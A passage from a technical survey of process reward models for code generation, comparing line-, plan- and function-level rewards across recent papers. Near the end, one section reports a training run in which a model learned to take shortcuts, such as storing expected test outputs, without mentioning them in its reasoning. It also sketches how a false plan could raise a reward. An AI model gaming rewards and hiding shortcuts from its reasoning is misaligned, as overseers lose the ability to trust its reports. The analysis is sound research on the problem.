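In reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. The policy was CodeT5+, a small model with 770 million parameters, and the main test set had 100 MBPP problems. Training with line rewards raised pass@1 from 18.0% to 18.7%, while training with an outcome reward model built from the same data raised it to 20.1%. But with 80 attempts per problem, the policy trained with line rewards solved 63.8% of the problems, compared with 57.9% for the one trained with that outcome model. Other outcome-based methods reached up to 62.0%, so the lead over the best of them was about two problems. Line rewards seem to have preserved a wider range of solutions, which is valuable but isn't evidence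 that the PRM could identify which line was wrong.

In the version published in November 2025, Ye and colleagues describe the teacher as rewriting "statement lines or blocks", so even this project no longer relies only on single lines.

### Security flaws

Labels on unfinished code are more promising for security. Whether `<` or `<=` is right depends on what a particular search is for, but almost no program should let a stranger read private files. A labeller can therefore often recognize dangerous code without knowing much about the program's purpose.

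*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to give such warnings while code is being written. The researchers split programs into blocks at blank lines rather than at every line, then merge or split some blocks to follow the program's syntax, and discard blocks that contain only comments. They get their training labels mainly by comparing a vulnerable program with its repaired version. They label a block of the vulnerable program as vulnerable if the repair changed it, and label every block of the repaired version as secure.

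According to the analysis by Yu and colleagues, human experts can spot flaws after reading 40% to 60% of the code, with a warning sign at about 40% of the tokens and confirmation at about 60%. Suppose a web server adds a file name supplied by a user to the path of a public folder. The name might contain `../`, which leads out of the folder, so an expert would become suspicious at once. But the next few lines could still make the program safe by rejecting any path outside the folder. The expert can confirm the flaw only when the program opens the file without such a check.

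So even here, a label on the first suspicious line would be a prediction about later code, though often a good one. Comparison with repaired programs has a related problem, because if the repair only inserts a missing check, the vulnerable version has no changed text to label.

When the PRM chose among possible continuations, the share of first attempts that were both working and secure rose by about 13 points on CWEval, a benchmark for secure code. The gains in detecting flaws are harder to interpret. On PreciseBugs, a collection of real bugs, the PRM's F1 score was 100 for blocks in unfinished programs but 59 for complete programs. An unfinished program contains less information, so the perfect score probably reflects some pattern in the data other than the flaws. Yu and colleagues had already excluded two datasets from training because the vulnerable programs in them were much longer than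 the secure ones, and a model could have learned to judge by length.

### Sharing out the reward for a finished patch

*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent test of line-level rewards, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write patches for faulty programs. One reward model scores the finished patch, and a second divides that score among runs of consecutive changed lines. The shares always add up to that score, so extra lines can't increase the total.

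To train the second model, the team tested patches and treated every group of consecutive lines in a successful patch as good. For a failed patch, they used the error report where possible, and gave negative labels to changed lines on the path that led to the failure. They also tried other ways of dividing the reward. In the table below, a hunk is a group of nearby changes and the unchanged lines around them. The figures are the percentages of Python bugs fixed in SWE-bench Verified and Java bugs fixed in Defects4J.

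| How the reward is shared | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole patch | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Equally among tokens | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| By hunk | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| By statement | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| By run of changed lines | 40.7 | 24.8 |

The gain of 2.4 points over a single reward appeared in all three training runs. This is good evidence that dividing a program into lines can help, and that some divisions are better than others, since sharing the reward equally among tokens made results worse.

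However, it doesn't show that lines are better units of meaning than statements. On the Python bugs, the two differ by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The difference on Java is larger, but finding statements requires a parser for each language, and the statement method needs a fallback when no parser is available. Newlines exist in every language and even in a malformed patch. Li and colleagues claim only this practical advantage and say that lines are not always the best semantic units. Their method also divides the reward after the patch is finished, so it doesn't judge a line before the code that line depends on exists.

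Despite such results, line-level rewards remain unusual. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes correct execution as the dominant reward in recent practice, and all five rewards it compares apply to whole programs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends process rewards only as a supplement to tests. In October, *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) reported a search for a step-level reward model for code with released weights, a declared license and demonstrated results on completing functions. Neither of the two candidates it found met all three requirements, so the project used a PRM trained on mathematics for its Python experiments.

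### Where the improvement comes from

A PRM trained on mathematics can select programs better than one trained on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code and the reasoning that led to it. They used each to select programs written by three models on four benchmarks. The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. For example, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LiveCodeBench, the mathematics PRM raised accuracy from 14.2% to 22.6%, while the code PRM raised it to 18.7%.

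This fits the smaller result from *AdaptiveStep*, where most of the gain from selection didn't require labels on code. A PRM trained without any labeled lines of code can hardly have learned what makes a line a good step. It may instead detect more general signs that a solution is going well. But these experiments tested selection among finished programs, which is easier than guiding a model while it writes.

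The reinforcement learning results also make sense if line scores are estimates of value. Dai and colleagues say their labeling method can be seen as a "hard" estimate of a prefix's value. The estimate helped Qwen2.5-7B even when no line was rewarded, was most useful in long programs, and didn't require a score at every newline. A value exists after any token, so an estimate could help even in the middle of an expression.

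Feedback may not work equally well everywhere in a program. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a finished program that fails its tests alongside a correct reference program. A language model compares the two runs and looks for the first meaningful difference. Training then assigns the whole penalty or credit to the code at that point. In one example, a program that should find the longest strictly increasing subsequence uses `>=` instead of `>`. On the input [1, 3, 3, 5], the runs first differ when the program compares the two 3s, so the penalty goes to that comparison.

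With this method, which targets the first difference, a model solved 82.1% of the HumanEval problems. The score was 80.2% when training targeted the last difference, 79.6% when it targeted a randomly chosen piece of executed code, and 79.0% when it spread the blame equally over the whole program. The best and worst results are only about five problems apart, but the order is what one would expect if the location of the blame matters. On MBPP, targeting the first difference had a similar advantage, but targeting a random piece did slightly worse than spreading the blame over the whole program.

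Kumar and colleagues can assign blame with this precision because they have both the finished program and a reference with a similar structure. If the structures differed, the comparison could easily mislead. For example, if the reference is a half-open binary search and the failing program is a closed one with a mistake on line 8, the value of `hi` already differs after line 2, even though the closed search is still correct at that point.

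## Steps of a plan as the unit

A half-open and a closed binary search differ from line 2 onwards because they follow different plans. If the decision belongs to the plan, a labeller could try labelling the steps of the plan. A plan step states, in ordinary language, a choice the writer makes before or during coding. For the half-open search, one step might be "keep a half-open interval that always contains the answer". A model might write this in its reasoning or in a comment. *AdaptiveStep* found most of the uncertain tokens in comments.

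A plan step can state a decision more clearly than any line of the program does. A labeller can also judge some plan steps from the problem alone, before any code is written. For example, "Use Dijkstra's algorithm" is a mistake for a road network with negative edge weights, whatever code follows.

Checking a plan step is harder, because nobody can run a sentence. The one about the half-open interval sounds right, and many programmers would put it that way, but it is literally false of the search given earlier. When that program looks for 5 in [2, 5, 5, 9], the pair (`lo`, `hi`) reaches (0, 1). The interval then contains only index 0, while the answer is 1. What the interval contains is the undecided elements, and the answer can be `hi` itself. Someone who took the sentence literally would have to start `hi` at `len(a) + 1`, since the answer can be as large as `len(a)`, and write a different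 program:

```
lo, hi = 0, len(a) + 1
while hi - lo > 1:
    mid = (lo + hi) // 2
    if a[mid - 1] < x:
        lo = mid
    else:
        hi = mid
return lo
```

This is correct too. But with the same starting value and the ordinary half-open loop, a search for 10 reads `a[4]`, which doesn't exist, and crashes. So one plan step can lead to two correct programs and a broken one. The crash is hard to trace because the cause might be the vague plan step or the code written from it.

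Plans can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Are They All Good?*, a 2025 study of the reasoning that models write before code, describes a model that had to save a configuration file. The model planned to open the file, write the content and close the file, but overlooked a requirement about creating the directory. None of the written steps is wrong, so a labeller has no step to mark as negative.

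Gaps like this don't always matter. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) tested six reasoning models on 100 programming tasks and found that they often missed edge cases and boundary conditions. Yet incomplete reasoning correlated only weakly with failure, with a magnitude of about 0.22 on hard problems and 0.10 on standard ones. Presumably the models sometimes fill a gap in the plan while writing the code.

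### Judging thoughts by their programs

In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) score each step of a plan by running the programs it leads to. A language model builds a tree whose root is a programming problem. Each branch adds one plan step, which they call a thought, so a path from the root is a plan in progress. At various depths, the model finishes the plan and writes a program, which the team runs on hidden tests. A thought's label is the average pass rate, or share of tests passed, of all the programs that descend from it.

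The paper illustrates this with six programs. Suppose that the first three come from thought A, the last three from thought B, and that A and B both continue the same opening thought. The labels are then:

| Thought | Pass rates of its programs | Label | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96, 0.86, 1.00 | 0.94 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 0.52, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 of 3 |
| Opening thought | all six | 0.57 | 1 of 6 |

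Every program counts equally, so a branch that the search explores more often also has more influence on the thoughts above it.

Thought A gets a high label although two of its three programs are wrong. Li and colleagues want this, because under an all-or-nothing label a thought could get a zero even if each of its programs passed over 90% of the tests. But an average pass rate doesn't estimate the chance of ending with a correct program. Suppose one thought leads to ten programs that each pass 90% of the tests, while another leads to five programs that pass every test and five that pass none. The first thought gets 0.9 and the second 0.5, yet only the second ever leads to a correct program.

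When the team compared the two kinds of label in experiments, pass rates increased the share of tests that the final programs passed, but pass@1 stayed about the same. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using pass rates as rewards for whole programs. The models received feedback more often, but it didn't consistently push them towards programs that pass every test.

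CodePRM fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the labels, using 600 problems from APPS, a large collection of programming problems. The model takes the problem and the thoughts as input, as a PRM for mathematics would, along with the program and any error messages from the public tests supplied with the problem. The extra input seems essential. In the same paper, a PRM trained in the usual way, on thoughts alone, did no better than random scores in best-of-N selection.

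The table below gives pass@1 on 100 other APPS problems at each of three levels. GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 16 programs per problem. Skywork-PRM-7B is a general PRM for mathematics and code.

| Selection | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM | 54 | 52 | 23 |

The PRM trained on thoughts alone also had all-or-nothing labels, so both its input and its labels were different. The missing code and feedback are still the more likely explanation, because the choice of label hardly affected pass@1 in the separate comparison. GPT-4o-mini and an untrained version of the 7-billion-parameter model were also better at scoring thoughts when they could read both.

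However, some of CodePRM's lead may come from its access to error messages rather than from judging plans. A scorer with that access can avoid programs that fail a public test without judging the thoughts. CodePRM did beat GPT-4o-mini with the same feedback, so its training also helped.

It may still be possible to judge plans by themselves, even though the other PRM failed. Best-of-N tests whether a score predicts which program works, and a scorer could fail at that and still recognize a bad plan. For example, if 16 attempts at the search problem all plan a half-open interval and four have a slip in the code, no scorer of plans could tell which programs to keep, because the plans are identical.

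Li and colleagues also use the scores to decide which thoughts to repair, which is closer to tracing a failure. When a program fails a public test, the model rewrites the thoughts that scored below a threshold, such as 0.5, and writes the program again. Combined with a tree search, this solved 62, 57 and 29 problems at the three levels. An earlier search that also revises thoughts, but without a trained scorer, solved 59, 49 and 28. Raising the threshold made the model rewrite more thoughts but didn't reliably help. The team suspects too much rewriting turns sound thoughts into bad ones.

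### Scoring a plan before the program exists

In *FunPRM*, Zhang and colleagues argue that CodePRM is not a process reward model in the standard sense because it can't directly score a partial solution, which has no execution feedback. They also leave such methods out of their comparison because repeatedly writing and running programs takes a lot of compute and some benchmarks don't consistently supply public tests.

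To stop a model from pursuing a bad plan, someone would first have to let it write and test a program, and the score would then reflect that program as well as the plan. This is less of a problem for plans than for lines of code. A model can write a complete program after only two thoughts, as it does in CodePRM's tree, so scoring an unfinished plan is possible, though it takes a lot of computation. The requirement matters little when the scores are used to repair a program that already exists.

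A scorer can also work without running any code when it is in use. *SEER* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as one sub-task that a programmer could implement, and the last step contains the program. It builds a search tree of about 250 nodes for each of 10,000 problems. A program gets +1 if it passes every test and −1 otherwise, and each step's value is the average over the programs below it, which is 2*q* − 1 if a share *q* of them pass. In the small tree above, thought A would get −0.33, thought B −1 and the opening thought −0.67, so a step that CodePRM rates highly would get a low value in *SEER*.

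With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the trees for 29.5% of the problems ended only in correct programs, and those for 11.8% ended only in incorrect ones. To obtain failures on easy problems, the team kept the first part of a correct plan, hid all but the first sentence of the problem, and let the model continue. The team then put the full problem back above the misguided result. For problems with only failures, the team gave the model a reference solution, which it used to revise its reasoning.

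The team trained the model to write steps using the correct paths, and to predict values using both correct and incorrect ones. When solving a problem, the model proposes several next steps and keeps those with the highest predicted values. Half of the first proposals skip the plan and go straight to the code, because planning doesn't always help. Prompting DeepSeek-Coder to reason step by step had raised its overall score on MBPP by 7.5% but turned 4.7% of its previously correct answers into wrong ones. In one example, a plan led to a complicated conversion to binary that failed on zero, while the direct answer called Python's built-in `bin()` and worked.

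The table shows pass@1 for the two models the team tested. The outcome-only row gives results for reinforcement learning on the same problems with rewards for format and correctness, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.7 | 18.5 | 83.5 | 33.2 |
| Outcome-only training | 74.3 | 20.1 | 84.7 | 34.1 |
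| SEER | 82.0 | 23.8 | 88.6 | 36.7 |
| SEER choosing steps at random | 76.6 | 18.6 | 84.1 | 31.3 |

Without the predicted values, both models lost more than five points on LiveCodeBench, falling to about their starting scores or lower. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a scorer needs test feedback to judge thoughts. The results may differ because SEER's training used 10,000 problems and CodePRM's used 600. Another possible reason is that the last step contains the code, so some of the benefit may come from choosing between programs rather than plans. Scoring only the finished programs would separate these two effects, but Gao and colleagues report only random choice as an alternative.

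### Rewarding the reasoning during training

CodePRM and SEER use their scores to guide a search. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use scores for reasoning as rewards in reinforcement learning. To train the reward model, they have a language model write its reasoning about a problem, then an improved version and a version with subtle flaws, such as a factual error or a logical gap. The reward model learns from pairs of versions. If it gives the better version a score *s*₁ and the worse one *s*₂, the loss is

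−log σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The loss shrinks as the better version's score rises further above the worse version's. Someone only has to judge which of two versions of the reasoning is better, without assigning a score to either.

During training, each response earns 1 for the right format and 1 if its program passes every test. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, is added only if the program passes. A correct program with reasoning scored at 0.6 therefore earns 2.6, while a wrong program with reasoning scored at 0.99 earns only 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same problem, so when every program passes, it can't learn from test results alone but can still learn from differences in the reasoning score.

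ReCode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score across several benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, while training with the format and test rewards alone raised it to 54.9%. In one example, where the task was to recognize perfect squares, the model trained without the reasoning reward did not account for negative numbers and failed the stricter tests. The ReCode model's reasoning covered them at the start.

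The condition that the program must pass was important. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to every response, whether or not the program passed, the policy learned to write reasoning that the reward model scored highly. The score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the quality of the programs stagnated.

ReCode counts the reasoning score only when the program passes, which gives up much of the benefit of process supervision. A sound plan with a small coding mistake gets no more credit than a bad plan, so the score can't help on problems where every program fails. Because ReCode gives one score to the whole reasoning, it is good evidence for rewarding a plan, but it can't show that individual plan steps are the right units.

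Judging reasoning was difficult even with a reward model built for it. The team collected 219 pairs, each containing sound and flawed reasoning for the same problem. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7% and DeepSeek-V3 66.9%. These models are old, and newer ones would presumably do better. The two people who checked the pairs mostly agreed, so the task isn't purely subjective.

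In *CoRe-Code* (2026), a planner writes an algorithmic plan in prose, and a separate coder turns it into several programs. The planner's reward combines the programs' test results with an estimate of their speed, so no model has to grade the prose. This stage of training changes only the planner.

Writing several programs per plan makes the reward depend less on a single coding mistake. Suppose the coder succeeds 70% of the time with a good plan and 10% of the time with a bad one. With one program per plan, the good plan gets the higher score only 63% of the time. With four programs per plan, it does so about 95% of the time. The reward still depends on the coder, just as a sampled label depends on the policy. A very capable coder might ignore a bad plan and succeed.

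### When the code doesn't follow the plan

All of these methods assume that the plan influences the program. While preparing their 219 pairs, Fan and colleagues found exceptions, which they call the "Reasoning-Implementation Gap". Some programs with good reasoning failed because of a small mistake such as a missing import, and some with flawed reasoning passed. The researchers had GPT-4o check whether each program carried out its stated plan, and discarded those that didn't.

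Both cases are easy to produce with the binary search. A model could plan a half-open interval and then start `hi` at `len(a) - 1`. The program fails, and a label based on tests counts against a sound plan. Or a model could plan a linear scan, checking every element in turn, and then write the binary search from memory. The program passes, and the plan gets credit for code that didn't follow it. A few such cases would average out over many programs. But if a model regularly writes its code from habit, the plan doesn't contain the decision and fails the first condition, even though it reads like a decision.

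CodePRM's tree provides a rough check of whether the choice between two thoughts matters. If thoughts A and B lead to very different pass rates over many programs, such as 0.94 and 0.21, it probably does. Equal pass rates would be harder to interpret, because both plans might be good, or neither might affect the code the model writes. An experimenter could then read the programs, or swap the thoughts and see whether the code changes.

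### Penalizing what a model writes about its plans

A reward for written plans can also create a gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by storing the outputs the tests expect.

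Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while shortcut-related features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages probably don't carry over to other training.

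How much the problem carries over to plans depends on where the reward for a plan comes from. In *CoRe-Code*, making a plan sound better doesn't increase the reward unless the programs written from it do better. The planner could still describe a shortcut to the coder, but hiding the shortcut would not increase its reward. When a trained model grades the plan, the policy can increase its reward by changing only the wording, as in the ReCode run without the condition on passing.

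ReCode's condition wouldn't prevent the kind of silence that Google observed. Suppose a model can guess the tests for the search problem and writes a program that returns stored answers. If its reasoning states this plan, the reward model might give the reasoning 0.1, for a total of 2.1. If its reasoning instead contains a well-written plan for a binary search, the same program still passes the tests and the total might be 2.9. The condition stops well-written reasoning from compensating for a failing program, but it doesn't stop a false description from increasing the reward for a passing one. To prevent that, the reward would have to include a check that the program follows the plan, like the one Fan and colleagues used to clean their benchmark.

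Another option is to reward only a short plan that the model submits with its program, not the longer reasoning before it. This would avoid direct pressure on the reasoning, where a reader might notice the model taking a shortcut. But the model might then decide everything in the reasoning and write the plan afterwards for the grader. The plan would still need to be checked against the code, which would be easier if each step were next to a piece of code that can run by itself, as a docstring is in a function.

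## Functions as the unit

A docstring is a good place to write down a function's contract. Here is one for the binary search:

```
def first_at_least(a, x):
    """Assumes: a is in ascending order.
    Guarantees: returns r, where 0 <= r <= len(a),
    every element before index r is smaller than x,
    every element from index r onwards is at least x,
    and a is unchanged."""
```

The contract doesn't mention `lo`, `hi` or any interval, and both versions of the search satisfy it. The half-open loop ends with the correct result in `lo`, as its invariant guarantees. The closed loop ends when `lo` is one more than `hi`. Every element before `lo` is then smaller than *x* and every element after `hi` is at least *x*, so `lo` again holds the correct result.

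The contract also allows only one answer for each input. If two indices *r* and *s* both satisfied it, with *r* smaller than *s*, the element at *r* would have to be both at least *x* and smaller than *x*. A caller therefore gets the same result from either version.

A labeller can reject the mixed versions without seeing any other function. The half-open loop that starts from `len(a) - 1` returns 2 for [1, 3, 5] and 7, but the element at index 2 is 5, which is smaller than 7. With lines as units, the labeller had to choose which of several lines to blame. All of those lines are inside the function, so a single negative label covers them, but it doesn't show which ones to change.

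Later code can't change this verdict, because the contract fixes in advance what a caller may rely on. Meyer (1992) compares a software contract to one with a courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the contract is complete, neither side can demand anything else, which Meyer calls the "No Hidden Clauses" rule. In the same way, the search isn't incorrect if it returns a wrong index for an unsorted array. It also isn't incorrect if a caller expects −1 when no element is large enough, since the contract requires the array's length in that case.

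In Sireum's *assume guarantee reasoning*, a guide to checking contracts by machine, each contract lists the outside variables that the function may change. The last line of the docstring above has the same purpose. It is needed because a search could empty the array before returning the right index, which could break the program that called it.

### Meeting a contract and choosing one

A function can meet its contract and still be the wrong function for the program. Suppose a program must count the exam scores above a pass mark, and a model begins with this:

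```
def count_above(a, x):
    return len(a) - split(a, x)
```

This is correct if `split` returns the index of the first score greater than *x*. But if the model then writes `split` as the binary search above, with that search's contract, the program returns 3 for the scores [2, 5, 5, 9] and a pass mark of 5, although only one score is above 5.

The helper meets its contract, so the mistake is either in the choice of contract or in how `count_above` uses the helper. Changing the contract to "first element greater than *x*" and rewriting the helper to match would fix the program. If the scores are whole numbers, calling `split(a, x + 1)` would also fix it without changing the helper.

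A grader can therefore check locally whether a function meets its contract, but needs the caller and the specification to judge whether the contract is the right one. A label should make clear which of these the grader judged. A model rewarded only for meeting contracts that it writes itself could easily exploit the reward by writing weak ones. For example, `return 0` satisfies the contract "returns an index between 0 and `len(a)`".

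Contracts still help with the second question, because they state how one function depends on another. If `count_above` came with a statement of what `split` must return, a labeller could judge `count_above` before `split` existed, and later judge `split` without reading `count_above`. *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) describes this division of work, in which callers must establish the assumption and the body of the function can rely on it.

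An ordinary docstring is only a comment, though. Koenig and Leino point out in *A Guide to Dafny* that a comment doesn't show that the code has the property it describes, and that someone may later change the code without changing the comment. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, programmers write the contract as part of the function, and a computer tries to prove that the code meets it. In Python, somebody usually has to write tests to check the code against its contract.

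### Scoring a program function by function

In *FunPRM*, published in January 2026, Zhang and colleagues use functions as the steps of a process reward model. Language models don't always divide their programs into functions, so the team prompts them to move repeated or separable operations into their own functions, put the main function before the helpers, and begin each function with a docstring. The main function's docstring should explain the choice of algorithm.

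This order puts large decisions first. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, December 2025), an earlier version of the method, gives an example whose main function chooses Dijkstra's algorithm and calls two helpers, `build_graph` and `dijkstra`, that come later. If the problem allowed negative edge weights, a scorer could recognize from the first function that Dijkstra's algorithm was the wrong choice, whereas a line-by-line scorer might first see only `import heapq`.

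After each function, FunPRM's scorer reads the problem and the program so far, then predicts a plus if the code up to that point looks correct and a minus if it doesn't. The function's score is the probability of a plus divided by the combined probability of a plus and a minus. The program's final score is the average of its functions' scores.

Averaging the scores can hide a failure at the end. Suppose a program's first four functions each score 0.9, but the score falls to 0.1 after the fifth. The average is 0.74, so this program would rank above a one-function program that scored 0.7, even though the scorer gave the finished version only 0.1. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics, would give about 0.07.

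Unfinished programs have soft sampled training labels, which are noisy. Results for finished programs are much more reliable, so Zhang and colleagues use the finished programs to correct the labels on the unfinished ones.

The method treats every noisy label as an adjustable number between 0 and 1. In each round, the scorer takes one training step on the current labels. The method then measures the scorer's error on finished programs and moves each label in the direction that would have made this error smaller. Take one prefix with score *f* and one finished program with score *F* and test result *R* (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). With a squared-error loss, the change in the prefix's label is proportional to

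(*R* − *F*) × (∇*F* · ∇*f*),

where ∇*F* and ∇*f* are the directions in which the scorer's parameters would have to move to raise each score. The product ∇*F* · ∇*f* is positive when training that raises one score also raises the other. So if the finished program passed but scored only 0.3, the method raises the labels of prefixes that the scorer treats similarly.

This makes the labels better at predicting whether a finished program will pass, but a function can meet its contract in a program that fails. In the exam program, a policy could still finish correctly after `count_above` by writing the right `split`. Few completions would succeed after the wrong `split`, so `split` gets the low label even though it does what its docstring says. FunPRM labels the ends of functions, but each label still estimates the value of the prefix up to that point.

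### How large the gains were

Zhang and colleagues first tested FunPRM on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight programs for each problem. Skywork-PRM, the general PRM from the previous section, scores code line by line.

| Selection | pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 101 |
| Skywork-PRM | 78.1 | about 102 |
| Outcome model | 79.4 | 104 |
| FunPRM without the function prompt | 80.1 | 105 |
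| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2 | 105 |
| FunPRM | 80.9 | 106 |

Without the function prompt, FunPRM gives each program one score, which makes it an outcome model of the same design. Comparing the two versions is the closest test of scoring functions against scoring whole programs, and their results differ by one problem. The earlier *DreamPRM-Code* also reached 80.9%, with a smaller scorer and only four programs per problem.

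Later work by the same group suggests that such differences mean little. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge that compares pairs of complete programs without dividing them into steps. When they repeated its evaluation on the same 131 problems with ten random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for one version of the judge and 1.3 for another. With programs by o4-mini, the judge reached 81.7%, one problem more than FunPRM. Skywork-PRM scored 74.1% in that comparison, four points lower than in the FunPRM paper, so the choice of candidate programs may matter more than the choice of unit.

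A larger comparison gives better evidence. It used 454 LiveCodeBench problems, including the 131, and four weaker models. The table shows pass@1.

| Model | No selection | Outcome model | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 19.6 |

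FunPRM's lead over the better of its two rivals ranges from two problems to nine. It also beat both with all four models on 340 problems from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries. A lead in all eight comparisons is unlikely to be luck, so the method as a whole probably helps.

It's harder to attribute FunPRM's lead to its use of functions as the unit. Skywork-PRM was a ready-made model, while FunPRM had trained on 601 earlier LiveCodeBench problems, so the two differ in training data and labels as well as in their units. Zhang and colleagues take the lead over Skywork-PRM as evidence for their label correction. The outcome model trained on the same problems as FunPRM, but it saw only finished programs and produced its scores differently. A cleaner test would compare one score per program with one score per function on the same fixed set of modular programs.

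All these models are now far behind the strongest ones, which presumably leave less room for selection to improve results. There was already little room with DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which solves about as many of the 131 problems as o4-mini. When Qin and colleagues used its programs, every candidate passed on 63% of the problems and none passed on 13%, so selection could make a difference on only about 31 problems.

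### Helpers that don't exist yet

Putting the main function first brings back some of the problems with treating lines as steps. The first prefix can't run because it calls functions that the model hasn't written yet. Its correctness may also depend on those functions, as `count_above` depends on `split`.

In one of FunPRM's examples, the task is to determine whether a sequence B occurs at least twice as a subsequence of a sequence A. The main function calls `find_earliest_positions`, stops if B doesn't occur in A, and then calls `find_latest_positions`. According to its docstring, the second helper assumes that B occurs in A. The main function's check guarantees that, but a scorer reading only the main function would have to guess that the helper needs it.

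A model could write the helpers first instead. Each function could then run as soon as it was complete, but a labeller wouldn't yet know what the function was for. `first_at_least` could pass all its own tests before `count_above` misused it.

Writing all the contracts before any of the code would avoid both problems. *CodeChain* (2023) prompts the model to do nearly this, starting with only the headers and docstrings of the functions it will need. In the experiments, this could make the complete solutions less correct, although the modular style helped in a later stage of self-revision. The models were much weaker than today's, but the result suggests that a format that makes code easier to label can also make the code worse.

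Some programs don't divide into functions. Even with the function prompt, o4-mini solved some hard problems in a single function. The label on that function is then an outcome label, as the binary search's label would be if the search were the whole program. FunPRM also improved selection on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of two sets of short problems whose solutions typically have one function. This suggests that part of its benefit doesn't depend on dividing the program.

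### Asking for modular code

The function prompt changes both the programs and where they are scored. Zhang and colleagues had three computer science researchers compare code from FunPRM with code from the unaided model. The researchers preferred the FunPRM code for readability and, where both programs were wrong, for reuse and ease of repair. People may well want such code for its own sake. But if models don't normally organize programs this way, the functions are a format imposed for the scorer, much like the one-step-per-line format in PRM800K.

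*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) asked models to rebuild 200 existing programs without prescribing any structure. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39 functions where the human originals had 133, and GPT 5.4 wrote 9 where the originals had 88. Part of the difference is that the models wrote less code, but their functions were also longer on average. Function-level labels on code that models write by default would therefore be coarser than the human originals suggest.

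Evidence is mixed on whether modular style makes models' code more correct. *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* (Kang, Seo and Kim, 2024) tested this using the example solutions in the prompt. A model rewrote undivided solutions as modular ones, and human programmers then removed the modularity by copying each function's body back to where the program called it. The resulting pairs of examples should differ only in modularity.

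On one set of competition problems, four of five models did better with the undivided examples, though two of the four differences were tiny. On a second set, the two models tested did slightly better with the modular examples. Kang and colleagues conclude that modularity is "not a core factor", and suspect that benefits reported earlier came from other changes made during the rewriting. Their experiment is unusually well controlled, but it tested examples and training data, and asking a model directly for functions could have a different effect.

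*MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2025) reports better results from a prompt that has the model plan a program at three levels of detail before writing it. On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.3% with this prompt and 33.8% with the best alternative. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% with the prompt and 74.2% with the best alternative. Adding a fourth level of planning made GPT-4o-mini worse. The prompt also lets the model write simple steps inline rather than as separate functions.

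Pan and Zhang also removed the modular part of the prompt while keeping the levels, and DeepSeek-R1's score on HumanEval fell from 95.1% to 58.5%. The model scored 93.3% with no special prompt, so the altered prompt must have done some harm of its own, and the drop is weak evidence that functions help. Together, these studies give no strong reason to expect that a function prompt will make a good model's programs more correct, or that it will do much damage if it leaves the model free to keep simple code together.

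### Tests for every part

*SciWalker* (September 2026) comes closer to judging functions by their contracts. It describes 8,178 scientific programming problems divided into 37,820 substeps, each with its own task description, interface and tests. One problem is to fit a curve to measurements from a chemical reaction. Its substeps include computing the errors of the current fit, improving the fit once, repeating this until the fit is good enough, and filtering out bad measurements.

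During reinforcement learning, a substep earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, whatever happens in later substeps. This suits functions, because a function that meets its specification shouldn't lose credit when a caller misuses it. However, each problem comes already divided into substeps, so training doesn't reward the model for choosing the specifications.

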